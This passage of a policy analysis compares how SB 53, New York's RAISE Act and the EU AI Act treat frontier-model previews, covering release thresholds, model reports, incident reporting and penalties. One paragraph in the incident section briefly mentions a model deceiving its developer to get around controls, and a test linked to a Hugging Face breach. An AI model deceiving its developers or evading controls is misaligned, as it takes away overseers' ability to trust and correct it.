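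The amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same compute and revenue limits as SB 53, the same definition of "deploy" and the same exclusion for developing or evaluating a model, and it requires the same transparency report. It covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which would include almost any preview open to the general public.

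New York goes further in one respect, by requiring large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop a frontier model in the state. They file it with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can fine a developer $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, but includes nothing about the model's safety.

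The office may also issue rules to implement the act and consider requiring more publication. It could use those rules to clarify when a preview counts as evaluation. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power under SB 53. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but this duty does not cover the definition of "deploy".

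### Placing a model on the European market

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", a category based on how capable they are. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's limit. A developer can contest the presumption, but not by arguing that it has added safeguards.

Many of the developer's duties depend on when it places the model on the market. That happens when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, interprets the phrase in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Its examples include offering a model through an API, in a chatbot on a website, in a mobile app or as a download,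 and copying it onto a customer's computers. The guidelines are not binding, but they will guide enforcement, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

The Act does not cover models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. This exclusion ends when the developer first supplies the model to the market, even if the developer considers that release an experiment. The Act's general exclusion for research and testing before that point does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

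In the guidelines, the European Commission (2025) also treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run until its retirement, including any further training by the same developer. A preview and the finished version are therefore usually one model. The developer places that model on the market when it opens the preview, so it can't wait until general availability to comply. A developer that offers a preview only in the United States has not yet placed the model on the EU market. It will have done so if another company builds the model into a product for Europe, unless the developer has clearly ruled out such use.

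The Commission may learn of a model well before any preview. A developer must notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed the compute threshold, and developers often know this before training ends because they have to reserve the computers in advance.

The Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation rules, but not if they pose systemic risk. The Commission counts the first upload to a public repository as placing a model on the market. So if DeepSeek's V4-Pro exceeded the compute limit, its MIT licence would not have excused DeepSeek from assessing severe risks before the April preview.

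### The Model Report

Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a Code of Practice or by other means. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the part on safety and security. A company that signs the code must complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market. By the time it places the model on the market, it must also give a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

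The report must contain far more than a Californian one. The developer must describe each version it offers and how the versions differ in risks and safeguards. It must also provide all test results relevant to severe risks, explain how it elicited the model's abilities, and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

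The developer must also justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, describe the conditions in which that justification would fail, and explain how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision. These requirements address the main weaknesses of OpenAI's December 2024 card for o1. They would not have required OpenAI to explain why it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that never reaches the market does not need a Model Report.

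The developer may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. It must first send an interim report that gives its justification, explains how it decided to proceed, and describes any major changes in the wider risk landscape, but it can leave out the full test results until later. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared 16 business days after the release, so a report on the same timetable would have missed the extended deadline by a day.

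The developer has to update the report if something seriously undermines the report's justification. Samwald and colleagues give further training, access to new tools and more computing time per answer as examples. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must repeat the risk assessment and update the report before customers get the new version. A company that gave an existing model control of a browser and relied on its old test results, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, could have trouble complying with this rule. SB 53 does not settle whether adding a tool makes a model "substantially modified".

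The developer must also send an update for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is due in less than a month, or the model meets the Code's test for being as safe as an earlier one. Google's policy of one full report per model family would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

### Four invented releases

Suppose that in 2027 a developer with revenue above $500 million has trained a model in New York using more than 10^26 operations. The developer has signed the European Code and offers the model in California, New York and the EU. The table applies each law to four ways of releasing the model.

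| Release | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free experiment, open to anyone | Almost certainly deployed. Transparency report due by the first day | Same as California. Disclosure statement due before development | On the market, since free supply counts. Model Report due by the first day, or an interim one |
| Paid preview | Deployed. Transparency report due by the first day | Same as California. Disclosure statement due before development | On the market. Model Report due by the first day, or an interim one |
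| Access for 40 vetted companies that look for flaws in their own software | Very probably deployed, since one third party is enough | Same as California. Disclosure statement due before development | Very probably on the market, since neither the Act nor the guidelines set a minimum number of customers |
| Access only for testers who evaluate the model | Not deployed. No transparency report due | Not deployed. Disclosure statement still due before development | Probably not on the market. Notice to the Commission already due because of the model's size |

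The American laws are clear about testers and leave little doubt about a paid preview. For a free experiment, the developer's best argument is that it wants feedback, and Google and OpenAI have both given similar reasons for early releases. A company could argue that everyone who uses such a release is helping to develop or evaluate the model, so the model has not been deployed.

The argument would probably fail for a release that anyone can join. People who use a free model to write software or plan a holiday are using it, whatever the developer learns from them. Developers learn from finished products too, so if feedback were enough, the exclusion would cover nearly every release. SB 53 also directs courts to interpret it liberally in favour of its purposes, which include giving the public timely information. Google's publicity for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 would also have counted against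 the argument.

The word "primary" is more open to argument when the group is small. A court might ask whether the developer gave the users tasks, collected their findings systematically or charged them. The exclusion would hardly apply to the members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, who were evaluating software, not the model. Anthropic published the model card on the day of the announcement. It is less clear how the exclusion applies to the outside pilot users who had earlier versions before that day.

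Gemini 4 Argon is a harder case. Google gave it to selected cyber defenders 13 days before the date on its model card and used early testers' feedback to adjust the safeguards. If Argon exceeds the compute limit and the defenders had it mainly to find and repair flaws, a transparency report was due the day they received it. Google may still have met that deadline by publishing the required summaries elsewhere or in an earlier version of the card. It could also argue that the defenders were mainly evaluating the model.

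In Europe, who gets access to a model affects how dangerous its release is more than whether the law counts it as a release. Samwald and colleagues list limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure. A developer can therefore cite restricted access in its Model Report as a reason the risk is acceptable, but it still has to write the report.

European law is least clear about internal use. The European Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Its *General FAQ* repeats the point. A bank that used its own unreleased model to decide on loans would clearly be covered. A developer whose staff use an unreleased model to write code for its public products might be covered, depending on how much they rely on it. If so,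 the first Model Report could be due weeks before any preview. For Mythos Preview, it could have been due around the time Anthropic's staff began using the model.

### Who reads the documents

The laws divide information between the public and regulators quite differently.

| Document | Reader | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report, California and New York | The public | By deployment |
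| Summary of risks from internal use, California and New York | The state office, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report of a critical safety incident, California | The state office, in confidence | 15 days after discovery |
| Report of a critical safety incident, New York | The state office, in confidence | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
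| Model Report, EU | The AI Office | By placing on the market, or up to 15 business days later |
| Summary of the Model Report, EU | The public | None stated |
| Technical documentation, EU | Companies that build on the model, and the AI Office on request | Kept up to date throughout the model's life |

The American rules better serve someone who tries a preview on its first day, because the developer must already have published something. But a summary can omit the test scores, and neither state requires the developer to specify which checkpoint it tested. The developer may also remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security, though it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

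The European regulator gets a much fuller account, but the public may see little of it. Under the Code, a developer publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce severe risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information from it. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* shows that the developer must also give technical information about the model to companies that build products on a preview, so these companies are better informed than ordinary users.

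Incident reports might eventually reveal problems that a preview's card missed, but the American definition of an incident is narrow and mostly requires death, injury or an actual catastrophe. A California State Assembly analysis notes that amendments to the bill limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI and a regulator might well disagree about whether the test that led to the Hugging Face breach was designed to provoke such deception.

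The European Code is stricter about such attacks. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and this duty applies throughout the model's life, including before release.

### If a document is late or false

In California, a large developer that publishes a required document late, or not at all, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company just over the revenue limit, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for Google it is trivial. Smaller developers must also publish the basic report, but the act's penalties do not apply to them. New York's act has the same maximum for a first violation and creates no right for private citizens to sue.

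Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and with good reason. This could cover a card that presents a weaker checkpoint's scores as evidence that the released model is safe. But the developer might reply that it reasonably believed the results still held, as OpenAI did when it reused o3-mini's near-final results.

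A large developer can also face a penalty for failing to follow its own published framework. This makes previously voluntary promises enforceable, but the developer still decides what to promise. For example, this rule would not have required Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, because its scaling policy did not call for the restriction. A company that promises less runs less legal risk, which may discourage precise commitments, such as a fixed level of hacking ability that would stop a release.

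The Commission has stronger powers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now request information, demand access to a model and order a recall. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. A recall would seriously threaten a hosted preview but have little effect on downloaded copies of an open-weight model.
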